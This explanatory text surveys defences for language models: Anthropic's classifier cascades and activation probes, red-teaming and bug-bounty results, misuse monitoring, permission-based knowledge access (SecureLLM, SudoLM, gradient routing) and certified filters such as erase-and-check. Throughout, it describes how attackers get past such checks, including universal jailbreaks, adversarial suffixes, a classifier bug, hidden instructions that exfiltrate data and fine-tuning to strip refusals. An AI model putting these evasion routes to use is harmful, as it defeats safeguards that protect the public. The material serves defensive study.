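A single exchange classifier then replaced the two separate classifiers. It reads the prompt first, then each new batch of output tokens together with everything before it. In human red-teaming, attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as with separate classifiers. But a larger network now had to read every answer, so filtering took 50% more compute.

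### A cheap stage in front of an expensive one

A cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap classifier on every exchange and an expensive one only on the exchanges that the cheap one finds suspicious. Suppose the cheap stage costs 1 unit per exchange and passes on 5% of traffic to a stage that costs 50. The average cost is

$$1+0.05\times50=3.5$$

units per exchange, compared with 50 for running the expensive stage on everything.

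The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a flag only leads to a closer look. But it must miss few harmful exchanges, since the second stage checks only what the first one flags. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

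In their first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per run as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. If one run of the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses $0.33+0.10=0.43$ units on average, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Reducing the first stage's compute was therefore the best way to save more.

### Probes on the model's own activations

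A probe can reuse the activations that the guarded model already computes for every token. The probe in this system is linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

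Let $\psi_t$ be the activations from all layers at token $t$, joined into one long vector. The probe has a weight vector $u$ and a constant $b$, and its logit at that token is

$$z_t=u\cdot\psi_t+b.$$

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless answer. The probe therefore averages the last $M$ logits before converting them into a probability:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t).$$

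With $M=4$, for example, the logits −4, −4, 8 and −4 have a mean of −1, which gives a probability of 27%. The third token alone would have given more than 99.9%. Four consecutive logits of 2 give 88%, so the probe still responds to steady evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. In the deployed system, they use a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

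The loss has to deal with another difficulty. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. An ordinary loss would push the probe to score the harmless opening as harmful too. The probe's loss instead gives each position a weight that depends on its current score:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\,\ell(y,p_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}.$$

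Here $\ell$ is the same penalty as in the first version's loss, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. Cunningham and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has only two positions, a harmless opening and a harmful ending, with smoothed logits of −3 and 3. The penalties are 3.05 for the opening and 0.05 for the ending. An ordinary average would be 1.55, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe scored correctly. The weights are 0.0025 and 0.9975, which reduce the loss to 0.056. If the same two scores came from a harmless exchange, the second would be a false alarm with almost all of the weight, and the loss would be 3.04. The loss therefore allows the probe to give low scores until evidence of harm appears, but heavily penalizes a confident mistake.

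Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse, as did reading fewer layers. The evaluation was static, however. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so it is better suited to deciding which exchanges need a closer look than to blocking answers by itself.

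### Why two imperfect detectors are stronger together

The final system averages the probe's logit with that of the external classifier. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors in their logits are equally large, with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$. The error in the average then has variance

$$\frac{v(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging halves the variance if the two detectors' errors are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$), because one detector's error often cancels part of the other's. It doesn't reduce the variance if the errors always agree ($\rho=1$).

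The table shows how this could affect two detectors that each catch 90% of harmful exchanges with a 0.1% false-positive rate. The figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that the threshold is reset to keep the pair's combined false-positive rate at 0.1%.

| Correlation of errors | Harmful exchanges that the pair misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

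On the red-teaming exchanges, the scores of the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues had trained all of them on similar data, so the difference is probably due to their inputs. An external classifier reads the text, while the probe reads what the guarded model has already computed about it. Combining the probe with an external classifier also let through fewer attacks than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but an equal mix of the probe and the larger classifier did almost as well.

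This advantage could shrink under adaptive attack, because the correlations were measured on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. That claim calls for caution, because in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study of multi-turn jailbreaks, an activation classifier often classified the same harmful answer as harmless once it followed a long conversation.

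### The January 2026 results

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Because the probe needs almost no computation, the system uses on average about 0.055 times the computation of one run of the compute-heavy stage, one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra computation when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

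The next table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
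| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Relative cost of filtering | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The evidence that this system is harder to break than the original is suggestive but weak. If the two were equally strong, chance would produce a split of their 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the final system about one time in seven. The three designs that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the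 questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests, which makes the results harder to compare.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers ran in the background. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but that earlier figure came from a small sample and a different set of forbidden topics. Compared with the 0.073% for separate classifiers in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The cost of running the classifiers fell much more than the refusal rate.

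### What Anthropic runs now

According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the newer system went into service in early 2026. The same design now covers cybersecurity as well as weapons. The security company NeuralTrust describes Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards as a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier. These safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where the search is more likely to be part of an attack. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

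The strictest filters are on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to approved organisations. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it, so a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer. Anthropic deliberately made these filters cautious, and in the first week even the question "What is protein?" was passed to the less capable model.

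*Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's own figure for false alarms, under 5% of sessions in testing. This is hard to compare with the 0.05% from January because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a session of 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with revised safeguards in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

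### What outside testers found

Outside groups have attacked these systems, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cunningham and colleagues thank all three but don't give their individual results. They report that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, although bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. The bounty participants' failure to find one in the final system is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped expert could do.

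In the most consequential outside test, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic had previously reported that more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak. A test for universal jailbreaks can miss a failure that matters. In this case one exploit was enough to cause alarm, although Anthropic says the technique did not reveal any capability unique to Mythos.

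Anthropic retrained the classifier, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* gives a success rate of over 99% at blocking the reported technique. That figure covers one known attack, so it says little about the next one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may not have been free to publish a fuller verdict, since the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials had told it to stop making its evaluations public. (How such results support a decision to release a model is the subject of a later section.)

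### Misuse that a filter doesn't reach

A classifier can only block text that passes through it. During the 2025 bug bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

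Anthropic therefore uses other measures alongside the classifiers. One of its risk reports lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response to new jailbreaks. The company has since added self-assessment, in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its responses (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). Claude has already processed the conversation, so the rating requires only a short extra instruction and a few tokens of output.

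On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss. A 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, far too many to block. Self-assessment only marks conversations for further review, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Each rating includes a priority score that helps reviewers decide where to start.

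Attackers can also spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless. An exchange classifier is unlikely to catch this, because no single exchange contains the harm. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a test version of a monitoring service for businesses, which looks for patterns across requests. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi connects the service to an operation against about 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents. The service passes suspicious cases to the customer's own security team, because Anthropic can't read the conversations.

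## SecureLLM: tying a model's knowledge to the user's permissions

Constitutional Classifiers stop a model from outputting dangerous knowledge it still contains. A company that trains a model on its confidential records has a similar problem, but the forbidden content differs by employee. For example, a payroll clerk may be allowed to see salaries but not medical files. If both are in the training data, anyone who can query the model may be able to extract either.

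*SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep the medical files out of the weights that produce the clerk's answers, so that no prompt can extract them. A model that has only learned to withhold the files still has their contents in its weights. SecureLLM trains a separate fine-tuning for each protected data set, called a silo, and attaches only the fine-tunings for silos the user may access. Ordinary code checks the user's permissions, as it does when someone tries to open a folder.

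A simpler approach is to leave the records out of the model and let it search the documents the user may open. Alabdulkareem and colleagues argue that a model can't search accurately in material it doesn't understand. Their test case is translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which requires knowing the names of tables and columns, and these names may be secret. However, each test database had only two or three tables, so a developer could describe the permitted ones in the prompt. The argument for training is stronger for large collections.

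### One adapter for each data set

SecureLLM uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small adapter alongside it. For data set $i$, a weight matrix $W_0$ of the original model becomes

$$W_i=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}B_iA_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, and $B_i$ and $A_i$ are thin matrices that share a short dimension $r$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With $r=8$, the value used here, the two thin matrices contain 65,536 between them. A company can therefore store many adapters and attach them when a user logs in.

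A question may need several data sets, so the adapters have to work together without further training. Earlier methods mostly added or averaged them, which worked badly here. At most points in an answer only one data set is relevant, and the other adapters contribute noise. Alabdulkareem and colleagues instead keep the strongest response. One of their rules does this inside the network, comparing the adapters' outputs number by number at each attention layer. The better rule runs the whole model once with each adapter and combines the final scores, or logits. If $T$ is the set of permitted data sets and $z_i(v)$ is the logit for token $v$ with adapter $i$, the combined logit is

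$$z(v)=\max_{i\in T} z_i(v).$$

### A user cleared for two data sets out of three

Suppose a company has adapters for its personnel, sales and medical databases, and a user cleared for the first two asks which staff in the northern region earn more than a certain salary. The model has begun a query and has to choose the next column name. The logits might look like this:

| Candidate | Personnel adapter | Sales adapter | Combined |
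|---|---|---|---|
| `salary` | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| `region` | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `diagnosis` | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If these were the only candidates, `salary` would have a probability of about 95%. Once the model has written the salary condition, the sales adapter can supply a high score for `region`, and the query draws on both databases.

The medical adapter might give `diagnosis` a logit of 7 when someone asks about an illness, but the server never attaches it for this user. Write $\Delta_i$ for everything that adapter $i$ adds to the model. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

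$$p(y\mid x)=F\big(x;\ W_0,\ \Delta_{\text{personnel}},\ \Delta_{\text{sales}}\big).$$

The medical records don't appear on the right-hand side. If someone replaced all of them with different ones, this user would get the same answers with the same probabilities, whatever the prompt, so the answers can't carry any information about the records. Alabdulkareem and colleagues base their security claim on this argument and report no attack on the system.

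The argument assumes that the shared base model $W_0$ was not trained on the medical records. If the company first trained $W_0$ on all its documents, every user would have access to whatever the model had memorised. The permitted data sets must not contain copies of medical information either, because a personnel adapter trained on a note about someone's sick leave could reveal the illness. The server must also attach the right adapters and keep earlier answers from a doctor's session out of the clerk's. Even then, a base model trained on common database designs can predict that a medical table has a column called `diagnosis`.

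Alabdulkareem and colleagues also claim that the design solves prompt injection, in the sense that users can't reach data they have no permission for. This doesn't cover leaks of data the user is allowed to see. If a user is cleared to see salary data and their assistant can send email, a hidden instruction could still make it send that data to an outsider. Attaching fewer adapters limits the damage, and the paper suggests doing this when a user writes to a colleague with fewer permissions.

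### How well the adapters work together

Access to an adapter follows a fixed rule, but the quality of the combined answers depends on what the adapters learned. To measure that quality, Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained three adapters for Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, each on a different artificial database. They asked questions that needed one, two or all three databases. The score is the number of changes needed to turn the model's search conditions into the correct ones, divided by the size of the correct conditions, so a perfect query scores 0.

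| Databases needed | One adapter trained on every combination | One adapter trained on all three, no combinations | Separate adapters, outputs added | SecureLLM, highest logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

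The adapters in the first two columns of scores are insecure because they contain all the data. SecureLLM did at least as well as the second insecure adapter on every question that spanned databases. When ChatGPT rephrased the questions, the two scored about the same, averaging 0.30 for SecureLLM and 0.28 for the insecure adapter.

These scores don't show that the combined model gives correct answers. Alabdulkareem and colleagues report how often queries returned the right result, but only for the insecure adapters. The insecure adapter trained without combinations was right at most 1.7% of the time on the table's cross-database questions, so SecureLLM's queries probably failed often too. The researchers expect a stronger base model to do better. They also attached all three adapters in every test, so they never measured how well the system serves a user cleared for only two.

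SecureLLM avoids storing a separate model for every set of permissions. With $N$ data sets there are $2^N-1$ combinations, which is 7 for three data sets and more than a million for 20. SecureLLM needs only 20 adapters for 20 data sets. But the logit rule runs the model once per adapter, so answering a user cleared for all 20 would take about 20 times the usual computation.

### SudoLM: one model and a secret key

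*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) keeps all the knowledge in one model and trains it to check for a password, a string of ten random tokens that authorised users put in the system prompt. Training uses direct preference optimisation, as SecAlign does. When a privileged question comes with the password, the preferred answer is a detailed one and the rejected answer is a refusal. Without the password, the refusal is preferred and the detailed answer is rejected. The model therefore withholds privileged knowledge from users without the password, but that knowledge stays in the weights that serve everyone.

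In a test with medical questions, Llama 3 8B correctly answered or refused 99.8% of the time, and its general abilities barely changed. A second test used facts about invented authors, some of them privileged. The same model made the right choice in 94.75% of cases, but a model that answered everything would have scored 90.9%, because only one test question in eleven called for a refusal. Based on the published precision and recall, Llama 3 8B answered about 43 of the 400 questions it should have refused, Llama 2 7B about 69, and Llama 2 13B about 5.

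That is hard to reconcile with another result from Liu and colleagues, who tried 30 random wrong keys and found that the models refused every privileged question. Guessing is also the least likely attack, since ten tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 allow about $10^{45}$ keys. An attacker would be more likely to steal the key or look for a jailbreak, and anyone with the weights could try to remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

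Liu and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a leaked key. Their design has one fixed key and only two levels of access, while a company may have dozens of levels. Teaching a model more complicated permissions may not work well. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several interacting access rules.

### Gradient routing: training knowledge into removable parts

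Gradient routing decides during training where in the network a piece of knowledge will go. Normally every training text adjusts all the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set aside a removable part of the network and limit how much restricted text can change the rest. In the simplest case, the update to the remaining weights $\theta_{\text{keep}}$ is

$$\theta_{\text{keep}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{keep}}-\eta\,m(x)\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{keep}}}L(x),$$

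where $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $m(x)$ is 0 for restricted text and 1 for everything else. After training, the developer deletes the removable part. The deletion is certain, but how much of the knowledge goes with it depends on how training distributed that knowledge.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the restricted set. When they labelled every restricted story, the most robust method was filtering, which leaves those stories out of training. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but general performance suffered. They explain this by absorption, meaning that once the removable part has learned to handle a topic, it also handles unlabelled text on that topic, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to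 learn it.

Deletion was less selective in the larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the part meant for virology raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts and 0.03 higher on the web text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM also switches off the removable part while the model trains on some of the general text, so that the rest learns to work without it. They used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text an attacker would need to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning.

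| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal states on the topic | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The gap between RMU and the other methods shows the difference between knowledge that is suppressed and knowledge that is absent from the weights. Fine-tuning can quickly recover suppressed knowledge, but it has to teach absent knowledge again.

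Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage into the remaining weights, using a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled and deleted the Spanish part of the model after training. The model then predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% had leaked. Leakage fell as models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. In the Wikipedia test, SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. SGTM offers no protection if an attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt.

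### Many permission profiles from one training run

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) turn removal into a permission system called GRAM. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer and switch modules on or off for each user. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Its performance across five permission profiles was close to that of five separately filtered models, and it took a fifth of the computation to train. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and the virology module worked equally well alone and with the other three switched on. LoRA adapters performed worse when the researchers added them together, consistent with SecureLLM's poor results with addition, but the comparison didn't include SecureLLM's rule of taking the highest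 logit.

GRAM's guarantee is weaker than SecureLLM's because restricted text also trains the shared weights. In the 800-million-parameter model, each batch of restricted text had a 50% chance of updating them. This helps the modules work with the rest of the network, but some restricted knowledge can remain in the shared weights after a module is switched off. Roland and colleagues tried to recover that knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million restricted tokens, and found GRAM about as resistant as filtering. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of it. A company would also have to choose its modules before pretraining, while SecureLLM can add an adapter at any time.

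It was also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Jin, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) with REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a learned router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. REX finds the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does and adds copies of them. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text. The developer deletes the copies from the public version and keeps them for authorised users. A light round of RMU then removes hazardous knowledge that remains in the shared weights.

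The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Further training means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without the life-science material.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX after further training | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
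| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

REX kept much more of its effect than RMU did after further training, but the comparison favours REX. Jin and colleagues left the added experts attached during that training and removed them afterwards, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. An outsider who fine-tuned the public version would not have those experts.

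The Intern-S2 results also show how much knowledge can stay in shared weights. Deleting the added experts lowered the model's score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU cleanup caused the rest of the drop. Its score also recovered the most, as one would expect if the cleanup had mainly hidden the knowledge.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is "nearly impossible to cleanly separate" privileged knowledge from general ability by dividing up a model's parameters. REX's side effects partly support this. Qwen3.5's score on the MMLU exam fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the loss across the three models. Confidential records may be easier to separate than a science like biology, because knowing one employee's salary doesn't help a model with much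 else.

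## What mathematics can guarantee and what it rules out

SecureLLM's security argument covers every prompt a user could write, because the forbidden records never enter the calculation. Most learned defences can't offer this because untrusted text does enter the calculation, and developers can test only a small part of what an attacker might write. A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for attacks sampled in the same way as the test cases. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a defence holds for every input in a stated set, even untested ones. Its value depends on whether real attacks fall inside that set.

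### Bound propagation and small changes to an image

Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers. The usual set of inputs contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. There are too many such images to test one by one, but a minimum and a maximum for each pixel describe them all. Bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer.

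Suppose a tiny network reads two pixels, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. It computes two intermediate values and then a margin $m$, which is positive when the network prefers "cat" to "dog":

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-0.7),\qquad m=2h_1-h_2+0.1.$$

The pixel ranges put $h_1$ between 0.1 and 0.5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least $2\times0.1-0.2+0.1=0.1$, so the model classifies every picture in the set as a cat, not a dog.

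The true minimum is 0.3, higher than this bound, because no single picture gives both the lowest $h_1$ and the highest $h_2$. The gap tends to grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Better methods express each bound as a linear function of earlier values, which preserves some of the links between them. When the bounds are still too loose, these methods split the problem into smaller cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way.

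A typical question in the competition is whether one image of a handwritten digit keeps its label under all changes up to a given $\epsilon$. The organisers allow at most six hours for a whole benchmark, so 100 such questions would get 3.6 minutes each. One benchmark is named after VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. Teams can enter a benchmark without solving every question in it, so entering this one doesn't mean they routinely handle networks of that size. Llama 3.3 70B is about 500 times larger. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 140 GB, while the largest graphics processor offered in the competition had 24 GB.

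Proofs about language models cover smaller models or parts of models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at the scale of BERT-tiny (roughly 4 million weights) and GPT-2 (roughly 124 million). *BlockCert* (2025) certifies bounds for selected parts of TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all inputs to a real language model.

A successful proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The competition's earlier rules included a tolerance for rounding, so one tool could prove a property, another could present a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases remain.

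### Why rewordings form no comparable set

The main problem with text is that no known formula picks out all the sentences that make the same request and leaves out the rest. Larger computers wouldn't solve this. A verifier can define a small ball around the vector for "cat", but the ball will normally contain no other word, so the proof covers inputs that nobody can type, although someone running an open model could feed them in directly. A rewording may change every token and the length of the sentence, which puts it far outside any small ball. Yet adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

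Researchers can choose narrower sets, such as all the sentences produced by swapping words for synonyms from a fixed list, but an attacker can use words outside the list or make larger changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* instead builds its sets from groups of five paraphrases. In BERT-tiny, these sets revealed a difference between two attention heads that did not show up with a small ball around the input vectors. The paraphrase sets are more meaningful, but each contains only a small fraction of the possible paraphrases.

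### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoided this difficulty by choosing a set for which a short search is enough. Their defence, erase-and-check, protects against jailbreaks that add a limited number of tokens to a harmful request. It uses an ordinary safety filter, which labels a text harmful or harmless. For tokens added at the end, the procedure is:

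1. Choose the maximum number of tokens to erase, $d$.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Then do the same with the last two tokens erased, and so on up to $d$.
4. Block the prompt if the filter labelled any of these versions harmful.

This takes at most $d+1$ runs of the filter, so 21 runs protect against every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens.

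To prove this, let $P$ be a harmful request that the filter labels harmful when it reads $P$ alone, and let $\alpha$ be any suffix of $\ell$ tokens, with $\ell\le d$. When the procedure receives $P+\alpha$, one of the versions it checks has the last $\ell$ tokens erased. That version is $P$, which the filter labels harmful, so the procedure blocks the prompt. The argument doesn't depend on what the suffix contains or how the attacker found it. If the filter is partly random, the probability that the procedure blocks $P+\alpha$ is at least the probability that the filter labels $P$ harmful.

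For example, suppose $d=3$, each word is one token, and an application's PIN is confidential. Someone asks for the PIN and adds two meaningless words that happen to fool the filter.

| Tokens erased | Text the filter reads | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tell me the PIN blue lamp | harmless |
| 1 | tell me the PIN blue | harmless |
| 2 | tell me the PIN | harmful |
| 3 | tell me the | harmless |

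The procedure blocks the prompt because the filter catches the version with two tokens erased. If the attacker had added four words, the shortest version would still contain one of them. The filter might catch one of the versions anyway, but the proof would no longer apply.

### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the filter recognises when they have no suffix. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests without a suffix, so the certified detection rate was also 92%. A small DistilBERT-based classifier that they trained for the purpose recognised all 120 of its test requests, a certified rate of 100% on those requests. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with missing up to about 2.5% of similar requests.

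The test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, but an attacker can write new ones. A reworded request is a new $P$, and the theorem's guarantee applies to it only if the filter flags the new wording. The certificate therefore prevents an attacker from fooling the filter by adding tokens, but gives no further assurance that the filter will classify the request itself correctly.

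The theorem also does not limit false positives. A filter that blocked everything would have a certified rate of 100%. Each extra check adds another chance of a false positive, because part of a harmless prompt can look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a process" becomes "How do I kill a" when its last word is erased. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by including shortened harmless prompts in the DistilBERT classifier's training data. With $d=20$, the procedure passed about 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

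The certificate requires much more computation if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The table gives the number of versions to check for a 100-token prompt that may contain up to 20 added tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Harmless prompts in the tests by Kumar and colleagues averaged only about 14 tokens, but the faster filter still took 28 seconds per prompt when allowing for six scattered tokens. The web pages and files that an agent reads can run to thousands of tokens. One variant uses less computation by checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90% of one type of automated attack, but it has no certificate because it doesn't check every version.

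### Randomised smoothing and guarantees against prompt injection

Randomised smoothing derives a certificate from a vote. The classifier labels many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and the most common label wins. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, suppose the winning label has probability $p$, which is more than one half. No change to the input of length less than

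$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. The developer has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

This method scales to large images because it doesn't need to trace anything through the network. It suits text less well, since random changes to words can destroy a sentence's meaning. Kumar and colleagues adapted it to suffixes by using the shortened prompts as the noisy copies. A prompt is flagged only if a majority of its copies are harmful, which limits the certificate to suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens, or 10 when $d=20$. Erase-and-check covers 20 because a single harmful copy is enough. Kumar and colleagues justify this one-sided rule by arguing that users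 have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but the author of a web page might well want to make someone else's assistant refuse.

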